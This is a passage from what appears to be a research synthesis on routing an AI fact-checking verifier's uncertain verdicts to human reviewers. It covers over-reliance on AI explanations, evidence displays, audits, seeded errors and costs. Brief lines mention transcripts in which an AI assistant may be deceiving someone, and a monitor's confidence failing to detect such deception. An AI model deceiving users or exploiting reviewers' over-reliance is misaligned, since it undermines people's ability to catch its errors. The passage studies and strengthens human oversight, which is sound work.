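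The 45% is inferred from the other figures in its row. Seeing the verifier's reasoning and judgements helped reviewers most when the verifier was right, but when it was wrong, seeing them led many reviewers to a mistake they would have avoided unaided. This over-reliance cancelled most of the benefit. Showing the overall judgement with a confidence score also caused over-reliance. Showing the judgement alone lowered accuracy when the verifier was wrong too, but the drop could be due to chance.

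Evidence helped reviewers when the verifier was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that search results and quotations can be sound even when the verifier draws the wrong conclusion from them. The debate and the search results alone had little effect whether the verifier was right or wrong, perhaps because reviewers ignored them. The debate was twice as long as the next longest display.

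Paying for accuracy did not eliminate over-reliance on the verifier. In some groups, reviewers earned double the hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. With this incentive, unaided reviewers' accuracy on the sentences the verifier had got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, but reviewers who saw the reasoning and judgements still followed wrong verdicts.

These groups produced too few ratings per sentence for majority votes, so the researchers ran the evidence display again with 264 people. On the 280 uncertain sentences, individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 84.5%. Routing those sentences to this group gave a combined accuracy of 91.3%, two percentage points higher than routing to unaided reviewers.

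### How well the result holds up

The improvement from evidence was one of nine comparisons with the unaided group, and its p-value was 0.023. If no display had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value this low would be about one in five. Jain and colleagues do not mention correcting for multiple comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone designs a review process around it.

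They also chose the 0.62 threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, which tends to inflate the reported gain. The inflation is probably small, because a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the verifier alone. But 0.62 was among the best of them, so an operator who uses the method on new sentences should expect a somewhat smaller gain.

A larger problem with the 91.3% result is that the two-point difference mixes the effect of evidence with the effect of practice. The unaided ratings came from the first round, while the evidence round was open to everyone who had taken part before.

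A final round makes it possible to separate the effect of evidence from that of practice. The researchers recruited from the same pool of raters, who were by then more experienced, and had people rate all 1,918 sentences with and without evidence. Individual accuracy without evidence had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Routing with the same threshold and majority votes gave 90.3% without evidence and 90.5% with it. Most of the apparent benefit of evidence had disappeared, which suggests that practice accounted for much of the earlier gain.

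On the uncertain sentences, these practised reviewers' individual accuracy fell from 74.1% unaided to 70.0% with the fullest display, which showed the evidence, reasoning, judgements and confidence score. A display that helps beginners may make the same people less accurate later, so an operator who tests one on new recruits should test it again after a few months.

Routing itself survived this round. It beat the verifier again with fresh ratings, although on the same sentences and with the same verdicts.

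### A much smaller gain on a wider range of tasks

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried routing on factual questions, long documents, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered questions or judged transcripts instead of checking claims, giving 20 responses per item. The researchers took the most common answer and averaged the confidence the model stated in the responses that gave that answer.

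The answers came from 420 people, with at least three per item. Participants could use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they did not rely only on AI. Some of the human answers may therefore have shared an AI model's mistakes.

The researchers adjusted the confidence scores and chose the thresholds on 634 items, then measured accuracy on 952 others, which avoided the main weakness of the earlier study. The AI was right on 68.9% of those 952 items, and the majority human answer was right on 49.9%. The best combination of the two was right on 69.3%, about four more items than the AI alone.

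Even the 69.3% result overstates the value of routing as a way to save work. The rules that reached it also used people's own confidence, so people had to answer an item before the rule could choose between their answer and the AI's. A simple threshold on the AI's confidence reached 69.2%.

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so a perfect router would have reached about 78% accuracy. The actual routing rules achieved roughly a twentieth of the possible gain. They used the AI's answer on 93% to 99% of items, and the scores did little to identify which items should go to people. On the deception transcripts, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

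The study was also too small to settle whether the gain was real. Xu and colleagues had calculated that they needed 1,500 items to reliably detect an effect as large as the one Jain and colleagues found. After they set some items aside for choosing thresholds, 952 remained, and the effect was smaller than they had planned for. They estimate that their test had a 5.4% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.4 points, hardly more than the 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gain.

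### Factual questions and two suggested answers

The 180 factual questions in the test set are the closest to claim checking because answering them requires searching the web. The AI answered 86.7% correctly, people 69.4%, and the best combination 88.3%. The gain of 1.6 points over the AI alone is the same size as the one Jain and colleagues found, but it amounts to only three questions, out of a total gain of four in the whole study.

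People and the AI also failed on different kinds of factual question. In all 12 cases where people were right and the AI was wrong, a single direct search could answer the question, such as which was the oldest film Catherine Deneuve produced. The AI did better on questions that required combining several facts, such as who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born. A router could use the number of steps in a question as well as the confidence score.

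For the items where the AI was least confident, Xu and colleagues also tested showing participants the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 such items in the test set, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%.

Nearly all of the reliable improvement came from items the AI had got right, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On items it had got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. This kind of assistance brings reviewers' judgements closer to the AI's, but operators send uncertain cases to people for the judgements that differ from the AI's.

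On the 20 factual questions in this group, the majority vote fell from nine right answers to six, the same number the AI got right. Shi and colleagues later found a similar pattern when they showed people three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Majority accuracy on the items the model got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The researchers could not confirm that they had assigned participants at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

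In another method, the AI split each question into smaller tasks, answered those it was confident about and left the others to a person. This produced 11 right answers on the same 20 factual questions, which suggests that reviewers of long answers may do better with a single uncertain claim than with the whole text. The method got every deception transcript wrong because the AI created tasks about the topic of the conversation and none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

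### Why the studies differ

The routing formula explains most of the difference between the two studies. In the Google DeepMind study, people were 10.8 percentage points more accurate than the verifier on the uncertain sentences. In the later study, the majority of people were right on 35.2% of the 122 items where the AI was least confident, and the AI was right on 37.7%, so sending all of those items to people would have lowered the combined accuracy. Low confidence meant only that an item was hard, and many of the hard items were also too difficult for people without specialist training.

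The participants in both studies were members of the public. Most of them can check whether phosphorus feeds algae, but few can interpret the results of a chemical analysis. Sending specialist questions to experts might give a different result, but neither study tested this.

How much human review helps also depends on the strength of the AI. Shi and colleagues paired the same reviewers with two models on 240 factual questions. The reviewers' majority vote was right on 80.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 81.2% alone and 86.2% with the best of three routing rules. Gemini 3 Flash scored 89.2% alone, and the best rule added a statistically insignificant 0.4 points. A perfect router would have gained ten points over Sonnet but only four over Gemini, because people could correct fewer of Gemini's errors.

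Routing often fails even when there is plenty to gain, so a stronger AI does not fully explain the failures. Shi and colleagues found that people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items across their eight sets of tasks. They tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of assistance. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 points below those of people or Sonnet alone, whichever was better.

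People did better than Sonnet on low-confidence questions in some subjects but not in others. When Sonnet's five answers to a question about world cultures were split, people settled 33 disagreements correctly and Sonnet settled 17. On logic and reasoning questions with split answers, Sonnet settled 17 correctly and people settled 11.

Adding people could still help more than adding a second model, because people's errors were less correlated with each model's errors than the two models' errors were with each other. A perfect router would have reached 78% to 79% when choosing between people and one of the models, compared with 75% when choosing between the two models.

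Newer models have replaced all those in these experiments. An operator with a stronger verifier should expect fewer errors for people to correct. It should measure *h* and *a* on its own uncertain claims before paying for review. If people are no better than the verifier on those claims, no threshold will help, and the operator needs more skilled reviewers or better evidence.

### Learning when to defer

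With a fixed threshold, routing depends only on how confident the AI is. In a field called learning to defer, researchers instead train the router to predict whether the AI or a person is more likely to be right on a new item. The training examples include the AI's answer, a person's answer and the correct answer. Such a router could learn, for instance, that people do well on simple look-ups even when the AI is fairly confident.

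Routers that decide which cases go to people have had uneven results so far. Shi and colleagues trained one on 794 questions to choose between people and a small Qwen model. It sent 95.8% of new questions to people and did not consistently beat the better of the two. Another router, which used the confidence of both people and Gemini, chose Gemini every time and so missed all 418 errors that people could have corrected.

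The theory also relies on assumptions that rarely hold in a workplace. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes that every training example includes the experts' answers and that the experts' behaviour stays the same, and it leaves out limits on their availability. The practice effect in the Google DeepMind study violates the second assumption, since a router trained on the first round would have underestimated the same people later. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses experts who change over time.

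Other researchers set the threshold to limit errors. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) describes a method for labelling a fixed set of items, which could be claims awaiting verdicts. The AI labels every item and gives each label an uncertainty score. Experts label a small number of items, and the software uses their labels to calculate a cautious upper estimate of the errors that would remain at a given threshold. It then sends experts every item whose uncertainty score is above the chosen threshold. According to *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025), the method guarantees that the share of wrong labels in the finished set stays below a limit α with probability at least 1 − ε. The operator chooses both α and ε.

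In the Google DeepMind study, about 125 errors remained among the accepted verdicts, or 6.5% of all the sentences. An operator with an error limit of 5% would have had to send more sentences to people. Under the guarantee, an expert's label is correct by definition, so the 6.5% leaves out the reviewers' 80 or so mistakes. With those included, the true error rate was 10.7%.

### Auditing the verdicts that nobody reviewed

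Routing by confidence cannot catch errors that the verifier makes with high confidence. In the Google DeepMind study, more than half of the verifier's errors had confidence scores above the threshold. An operator can estimate how common such errors are by having people check a random sample of the accepted verdicts.

Suppose the operator audits 164 of the 1,638 accepted verdicts (10%) and finds 12 errors. The estimated error rate is 7.3%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 12%. Even if the audit found no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.8%. The audit corrects only the errors in its sample, about one in ten of the total, so it is mainly useful for checking whether the threshold is safe and whether the verifier is getting worse.

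The items used to compare an AI judge with experts must be selected at random. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) criticises the common practice of using whatever items are convenient, usually without justifying how many. It combines cheap AI ratings of every item with expensive expert ratings of some. The number of expert ratings needed then depends on how well the AI's ratings predict them.

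When cases are selected for human review at random, the conclusions do not depend on the AI's accuracy. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested audit rates of 5%, 10% and 15%, or 500 to 1,500 human labels. The method's statistical guarantee held even when the researchers gave the AI judges a strong bias or made their errors highly correlated. Poor judges only increase the number of human labels needed for a precise answer. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) uses random audits to control the long-run error rate among the labels that no expert checks, even if the incoming cases change over time.

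Audits can also correct the verifier's own count of how many claims are true. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the formula. If a verifier accepts a share *q* of all claims, and people's checks show that it accepts a share *t* of true claims and *f* of false ones, the share of claims that are true is

(*q* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

Suppose a verifier accepts 865 of 1,000 claims, and checks show that it accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The estimated share of true claims is then (0.865 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2) = 95%, higher than the 86.5% that the verifier accepted. The estimate becomes unstable if the verifier accepts true and false claims at similar rates, because the denominator is close to zero.

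*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) reports an audit of automated scores for a brain-imaging assistant. The researchers checked a random 20% of the scores (272) by hand and confirmed 261. The other 11 differed by only one step in severity, and none changed from supported to unsupported or the reverse. They checked each item against the recorded verdict, which may have made them more inclined to agree with it.

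An auditor has to be more accurate than an ordinary reviewer. The figures from the first Google DeepMind round imply that, on the 1,638 accepted sentences, the verifier was right about 92% of the time and the reviewers' majority verdict about 82%. If their mistakes were independent, they would disagree on 23% of the sentences, and the reviewers would be wrong in nearly three-quarters of those cases. An operator who counted every disagreement as a verifier error would estimate an error rate about three times the true one. Trained checkers, like the three who set the reference labels in that study, are a better choice for audits.

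### Using several reviewers

Majority votes were more accurate than individuals in both main studies. The gain was 5.5 points in the first Google DeepMind round, 9.4 points on the uncertain sentences in the evidence round, and 6.4 points in the study by Xu and colleagues.

These gains are smaller than they would be if reviewers made mistakes independently. In that case, five reviewers who were each right 75% of the time would produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. But real reviewers tend to get the same difficult claims wrong, and may find the same misleading page. When most people would get a claim wrong, adding reviewers makes a wrong majority more likely. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the majority was slightly less accurate than the average individual on one set of deception transcripts.

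The number of votes can also distort a comparison between displays. Shi and colleagues found that their unaided group accidentally included some older data, which gave it 7.26 votes per factual question, compared with about 3.15 for the assisted groups. The extra votes made unaided people look better than assisted people, and removing them reversed the result. An operator comparing two review methods should use the same number of reviewers for each.

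### What a correction costs

None of these studies reports the cost of each error caught, so the table gives a rough estimate based on the pace of work in the Google DeepMind study. Unaided reviewers there completed about 25 ratings an hour, and those with evidence about 15. The estimate applies those rates to the 280 uncertain sentences, at the £15 an hour that Xu and colleagues paid. It counts net corrections, meaning the verifier's errors that reviewers fixed minus the correct verdicts they overturned.

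| Reviewers for each sentence | Hours of work | Net corrections | Cost per net correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, unaided | 11 | 19 | £9 |
| About 5.5, unaided | 61 | 30 | £30 |
| About 5.5, with evidence and often with practice | 104 | 67 | £23 |

The first reviewer is by far the best value. The additional reviewers in the second row produced 11 more corrections for 50 more hours, or about £67 per correction. The figures combine different rounds, and the unaided reviewers' pace was measured on all the sentences, so the uncertain ones may have taken longer. The table also leaves out the cost of recruitment, training and running the verifier 50 times per sentence. Doctors or lawyers would cost many times more per hour, though they might correct more errors in their own fields.

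Whether £30 is a reasonable price depends on what an uncorrected error would cost, as does the threshold for flags. Sending more claims to people can lower accuracy as well as waste money. With a threshold of 0.75, unaided reviewers would have received 611 sentences, more than twice as many, and the combined accuracy would have been no better than the verifier's alone. Having them review all 1,918 would have taken about 420 hours and lowered accuracy by about seven points.

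## Whether reviewers should see a verdict, an explanation or only evidence

A reviewer can judge an uncertain claim unaided, or with the verifier's verdict, an explanation, the evidence, or some combination of these. Of the displays Jain and colleagues tested, only search results with quoted evidence raised accuracy. Other experiments also found that explanations can lead people to accept mistakes, but the size of the effect varies widely, partly because of what else is on the screen.

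### How total accuracy can hide a loss

Suppose a reviewer working alone judges 80% of claims correctly, and does equally well on the claims the verifier gets right and the ones it gets wrong. With the verdict on screen, the reviewer judges 90% correctly when the verdict is right but only 40% when it is wrong. If the verifier is right on 800 of 1,000 claims, the results are:

| What the reviewer sees | Correct judgements where the verifier is right | Correct judgements where the verifier is wrong | Total |
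|---|---|---|---|
| No verdict | 640 of 800 | 160 of 200 | 800 |
| Verdict | 720 of 800 | 80 of 200 | 800 |

When the reviewer sees the verdict, they correct 80 of the verifier's mistakes instead of 160. The total doesn't show this drop, but it matters because correcting those mistakes is the main reason to have a reviewer.

Let *w* be the share of cases in which the AI is right. If a display raises people's accuracy by *g* in those cases and lowers it by *l* in the others, total accuracy changes by

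*wg* − (1 − *w*)*l*.

Total accuracy rises only if *w* is greater than *l*/(*g* + *l*), which is 80% in this example. With a verifier that is right 95% of the time, the same display would raise total accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, although the reviewer would still miss 60% of the verifier's mistakes. A persuasive display therefore looks better as the verifier improves, even if reviewers get no better at catching its remaining errors.

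### Full article, passages or an AI explanation

Irons and colleagues tested three kinds of support on 162 members of the American public, 54 in each group. Participants checked details, such as where a study took place and what it found, that an AI model had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. They marked each of 15 answers as correct or incorrect. The researchers had asked the model for plausible mistakes and mixed them in, so on average 30% of the answers were wrong.

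One group could read and search the full article. A second saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer. The third saw a language model's explanation but had no access to the article.

| Measure | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
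| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The last two rows are a calculation from the group averages, so they are approximate. If people accept a share *c* of the right answers and catch a share *d* of the wrong ones, their accuracy is 0.7*c* + 0.3*d* and their acceptance rate is 0.7*c* + 0.3(1 − *d*). Subtracting one from the other gives

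*d* = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6.

For the explanation group, this is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3)/0.6, or about 40%.

The differences in total accuracy could be due to chance. The difference in errors caught was statistically significant, and people who saw explanations caught fewer than either other group. They were just as confident in their judgements, averaging 4.2 out of 5.

The explanations saved time, but not enough to make up for the missed errors. At these speeds, a reviewer would catch about 17 errors an hour with explanations, 17 with the full article and 26 with passages. These rates are rough because the researchers timed only correct judgements.

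If only 5% of the answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, total accuracy would be much higher with explanations than with passages. Out of 1,000 answers, people with explanations would catch 20 of the 50 errors and reject 18 right answers, for an accuracy of 95%. People with passages would catch 40 errors but reject 151 right answers, for an accuracy of 84%. Accepting all 1,000 answers unread would also give 95%. On these figures, passages are the better choice only if a missed error is more than about seven times as harmful as a wrongly rejected answer.

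The experiment was a harsh test of explanations because the prompt told the model to justify each answer, right or wrong. Sometimes the model instead explained why a wrong answer was wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations. But the researchers had told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, so many participants read a one-sided defence believing it was a check. A real verifier would reject many of the wrong answers, so reviewers using one should catch more than 40% of them. The result is more relevant to cases where a verifier accepts a false claim and explains why.

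People who saw explanations placed more trust in the AI that had extracted the answers. Their trust averaged 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the article group and 4.3 for the passage group. They trusted the explanations themselves no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages, so asking reviewers whether they trusted the explanations would not have revealed the problem.

People who saw passages accepted fewer than 70% of the answers, although 70% were right, which is a sign of under-reliance. Irons and colleagues suggest that people rejected what they could not confirm, and three paragraphs may not contain everything needed to confirm a summary. For short facts such as a location, the type of support made no significant difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. A reasonable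 design would show passages first and let the reviewer open the whole document when a claim combines several parts of it.

### Explanations compared with search results

An early experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), found the same pattern on factual claims. Its 80 crowd workers each judged 20 claims, half of them true, that other people had written to be deceptive. One group saw only the claims, another also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and a third saw an explanation that ChatGPT had written from those paragraphs. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date.

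People judged 59% of claims correctly without help, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. They took 2.53 minutes per claim with the paragraphs and 1.01 with the explanation, so the explanation looked like the better tool.

People did better with the explanation than with the paragraphs when ChatGPT's answer was right, scoring 87% compared with 79%. When the answer was wrong, they scored 35% with the explanation and 54% with the paragraphs. People who saw only the claims scored 49% on the ones ChatGPT got wrong, so people did worse with a wrong explanation than with none.

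ChatGPT's answers were right on 78% of the claims, so people who read its explanations did slightly worse than if they had always agreed with it. They rejected some correct explanations and accepted most of the wrong ones. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on correct ones, which suggests that they did not find the wrong ones suspicious.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effects of explanations and sources. They gave 308 people eight yes-or-no or two-choice questions, each with an answer that supposedly came from a model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with three links to web pages, some with both and some with neither. The "overall" column is the average of the other two:

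| Shown with the answer | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

The explanation raised overall accuracy by about three points but made people less likely to reject a wrong answer. Sources helped in both cases. Adding an explanation to the sources helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

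The best display again depends on how often the AI is right. By the formula above, adding an explanation to sources raises total accuracy once the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would score about 74% with both and 69% with sources alone. But accepting every AI answer would score 90%, so high total accuracy is a poor reason to choose a display for reviewers.

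The scores were low partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, and asked participants not to search the web. The sources in the study were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Bad sources might not help, or might make a wrong answer look better supported.

Participants opened none of the source links in about three-quarters of cases, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but did not open them. The people who clicked may have been more careful in general, so the gap does not measure the effect of clicking.

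Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. When a wrong answer's explanation contradicted itself, people were still right only 30.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% when the explanation was consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations had such contradictions, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions, but this would help only with errors that produce one.

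### Keeping the evidence next to the explanation

Explanations did much less harm in an experiment where participants could easily open the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two documents that opened in the same window. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was or was not certain, and a third saw neither.

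People used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. They used wrong verdicts 39% of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32% with an explanation of the certainty and 36% with neither. These differences could be due to chance. The study was too small to rule out a slight effect, but it does rule out one as large as Irons and colleagues found.

Access to evidence probably explains much of the contrast. In the Australian experiment, the explanation replaced the article, so people could not compare the two. In Warren and colleagues' study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Kim and colleagues' participants had to leave the page to read a source, and few did.

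The explanations were also easier to check, because they quoted the documents and described how each quotation affected the result. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, summarises five earlier studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. A reviewer can compare a quotation with the open document in seconds, but still has to do nearly all the work when given a fluent paragraph without quotations.

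Warren and colleagues' result might also look better than it would in practice, because their participants could choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. Anyone in doubt could choose more research without penalty, and people did so for 27% of the correct verdicts, but a reviewer with a queue of claims must eventually decide on each one.

The researchers first asked people to judge the claims true or false. In trial sessions, people often read the evidence and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit. Reviewers with enough time and good documents may therefore need the verdict much less than designers assume.

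Even so, fewer people opened all the evidence when they were given an explanation: 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations, compared with 83% without one. Skipping evidence saves time when the explanation is sound, but a reviewer who skips a document cannot notice if the explanation left out something important in it.

Evidence can also mislead reviewers. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, so participants tried to guess which were reliable. Some took statistics as a sign of credibility, although false claims can include them too. Reviewers need to see a passage's source and date as well as its text.

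### When a language model helped more than web search

The most favourable evidence for AI help comes from Guo and colleagues, whose 2025 study of Chinese rumours included an experiment with 48 people. Its 12 participants from each of four education levels, from elementary school to master's degree, worked alone, with the Baidu search engine, with GPT-4o, or with GPT-4o and web search together. They judged 140 items, half from before November 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ended, and half from after. These are averages over the four education levels:

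| Help available | Items before November 2023 | Items after November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 68.3% |
| Web search | 78.3% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o | 82.8% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o and web search | 84.5% | 81.9% |
| GPT-4o without a person | 78% | 71% |

People with GPT-4o did better than people with web search in six of the eight combinations of education level and period, and people with both did best in all eight. People with GPT-4o were also more accurate than GPT-4o alone in every combination, so they must have corrected more mistakes than they introduced. Si and colleagues' participants did not achieve this complementarity.

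GPT-4o's advantage over search came mainly from people with less schooling and from older items. On items from before the cut-off, people with an elementary education scored 79.3% with GPT-4o and 68.7% with search, while those with a master's degree scored 85.0% and 85.7%. On newer items, GPT-4o's average advantage was less than one percentage point. A reviewer checking recent claims should therefore have web search even if a language model is available.

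The experiment was small. If Guo and colleagues divided each education level evenly, each condition had only three people from each level, and one unusually good or careless participant could move an average by several points. They also did not separate the results by whether GPT-4o was right. People using GPT-4o may have caught fewer of its errors than people using search would have, even though their overall score was higher.

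### Labels, reasoning and signs of certainty

Like an explanation, a label alone can mislead people. Xu, Han and colleagues (2024) asked crowd workers to judge statements with and without a language model's labels and explanations in *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment*. Wrong labels misled the workers, and those who saw the model's output tended to rate statements as more truthful than they were.

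However, these workers were less confident when their mistake came from relying on the model. An operator could therefore record each reviewer's confidence and send a case to a second reviewer when the first agrees with the verdict but is unsure. The average confidence scores in Irons and colleagues' study would not have been useful as a warning of such mistakes, but individual scores within a group might be.

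Many chatbots now display a version of their reasoning before the answer. *Seeing the reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports an online study of factual verification with 68 people. The study varied whether this reasoning was correct, whether it sounded certain, and whether it appeared at once, after a delay or on request. People were more likely to follow the advice when the reasoning was correct or sounded certain, and less likely to when it sounded uncertain. The timing had no significant effect. Operators should therefore check the calibration of wording that conveys certainty or uncertainty, as well as the calibration of numerical scores.

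*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of displayed reasoning on problems that people could not easily check. High-school graduates, 25 in each group, judged AI answers to hard science and maths questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were wrong |
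|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues call the last column "false trust" and conclude that one-sided arguments and displayed reasoning increase it. Their figures do not support this, since false trust was highest when people saw only the answer. The argument for the answer did make people accept slightly more wrong answers, but also many more right ones.

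They also report that people judged both right and wrong answers better only when shown arguments for and against, but the summary helped with both too, by a smaller margin. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between 54.2% and 46.9% is about one standard error and could easily be chance.

Most of these studies tested members of the public, but expertise alone may not protect professional reviewers. *VArify* (2026), which describes a tool for checking answers about food science, cites a study in which even experts in the type of database involved trusted wrong AI answers too much when the answers came with helpful-looking diagrams.

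### Judging before seeing the verdict

One remedy is to hide the verdict until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts automatic acceptance of advice. The evidence comes from tasks other than fact-checking. According to *AI Watchdog*, cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations did. But in a study of 373 people who assessed the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, three versions of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations.

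*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) also warns that compulsory checking can take up scarce time or become a ritual, and that people who commit to a mistaken first view may become more attached to it. A reviewer who has already clicked "supported" may look for reasons to dismiss a verdict of "contradicted".

Recording a first judgement also gives the operator two separate opinions on each claim, which is useful even if it changes no one's mind. The verifier in the earlier example catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. A reviewer might catch 74% and wrongly reject 9%, the rates calculated for people with the full article in Irons and colleagues' study. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only about 3 of the 50 false claims in 1,000, compared with 10 if the reviewer simply followed the verdicts.

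If the reviewer judged each claim before seeing the automated verdict, the judgement and the verdict would disagree on about 180 claims, which would need a further check. The reviewer would also have to judge all 1,000 claims instead of only the uncertain ones, so this arrangement suits cases where a missed error has very serious consequences. The operator must keep the first judgement on record even if the reviewer changes it after seeing the verdict, because the revised judgement is no longer independent.

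### Showing both sides

Si and colleagues had ChatGPT argue both that each factual claim was true and that it was false, and showed people the two arguments side by side. This reduced over-reliance compared with a single explanation, but people were no more accurate than when they saw only the Wikipedia paragraphs. Showing the paragraphs with a single explanation also reduced over-reliance, but again people were no more accurate than with the paragraphs alone.

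One of their examples shows how opposing arguments can help. The claim, which was true, was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. To argue that this was false, ChatGPT treated proposals for future missions as visits, and wrote that having 14 moons contradicted having more than 13. A careful reader can see that this argument fails. A stronger model might write a better case for the wrong side, so results from 2023 may overstate how easily reviewers can tell which argument is right.

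In Jain and colleagues' study, two opposing outputs from the verifier neither helped nor hurt significantly. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues offered people a model's two most likely answers, which helped mainly on the items the model had got right. Palod and colleagues found a more encouraging result with exam problems, but the people who said they already knew how to solve a problem were right 61.5% of the time with both arguments and 80.0% with only the answer, although these subgroups were small. On present evidence, two-sided arguments are a safer choice than a one-sided explanation, but reviewers who can read the evidence have little to gain from them.

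### Training with feedback

Telling reviewers after each judgement whether they were right might teach them when to doubt the verifier. None of the experiments above tested this. The closest evidence is the practice effect in Jain and colleagues' study, but it does not isolate the effect of feedback. Kim and colleagues gave no feedback, so their participants had no direct way to learn that the AI was wrong half the time.

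Ordinary work rarely shows reviewers that they rely on the verifier too much. If the verifier is right on 95% of claims, a reviewer who always agrees with it will be right 19 times out of 20. Training should therefore include a much higher share of wrong verdicts than reviewers will see on the job, but enough right ones that rejecting everything also fails. Afterwards, the operator should check that reviewers have not become too suspicious for normal work.

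### Seeded errors

An operator can also plant false claims among the real ones, as Huang and colleagues did when they tested expert labellers. This directly measures how many errors each reviewer catches, which total accuracy does not. Reviewers who know that some claims are planted may also stay more alert, but none of these experiments tested whether that reduces over-reliance.

The most informative seeds are false claims that the verifier has accepted. If the display includes explanations, the verifier should also have produced a convincing one for each of these claims. If the verifier marks every seed as contradicted, a reviewer can catch them all by following the verdicts. Seeds should resemble the model's real mistakes. The operator must remove them before anyone uses the output.

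Twenty seeded errors are enough to reveal a serious problem. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors will find at least 13 of the 20 about 97% of the time, while one who catches 40% will do so about 2% of the time.

The same method can help an operator choose between displays. Reviewers use each display in turn, or are randomly assigned to one, and the operator compares the share of seeded errors they catch and the share of true claims they wrongly reject. A gap as large as the one between passages and explanations in Irons and colleagues' study would soon be obvious. A smaller gap, such as the one between catch rates of 74% with the full article and 81% with passages, would take about 550 seeded errors per display to have an 80% chance of being detected.

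## Marking doubtful claims for ordinary readers

Few readers of a chatbot's answer will stop to examine the evidence, so a mark on a doubtful claim has to be clear at a glance. If someone misreads the mark, nobody is there to correct them.

### Marks in use

The simplest mark is a general warning, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." It applies equally to every sentence, so it doesn't help the Michigan voter choose which of the five to check.

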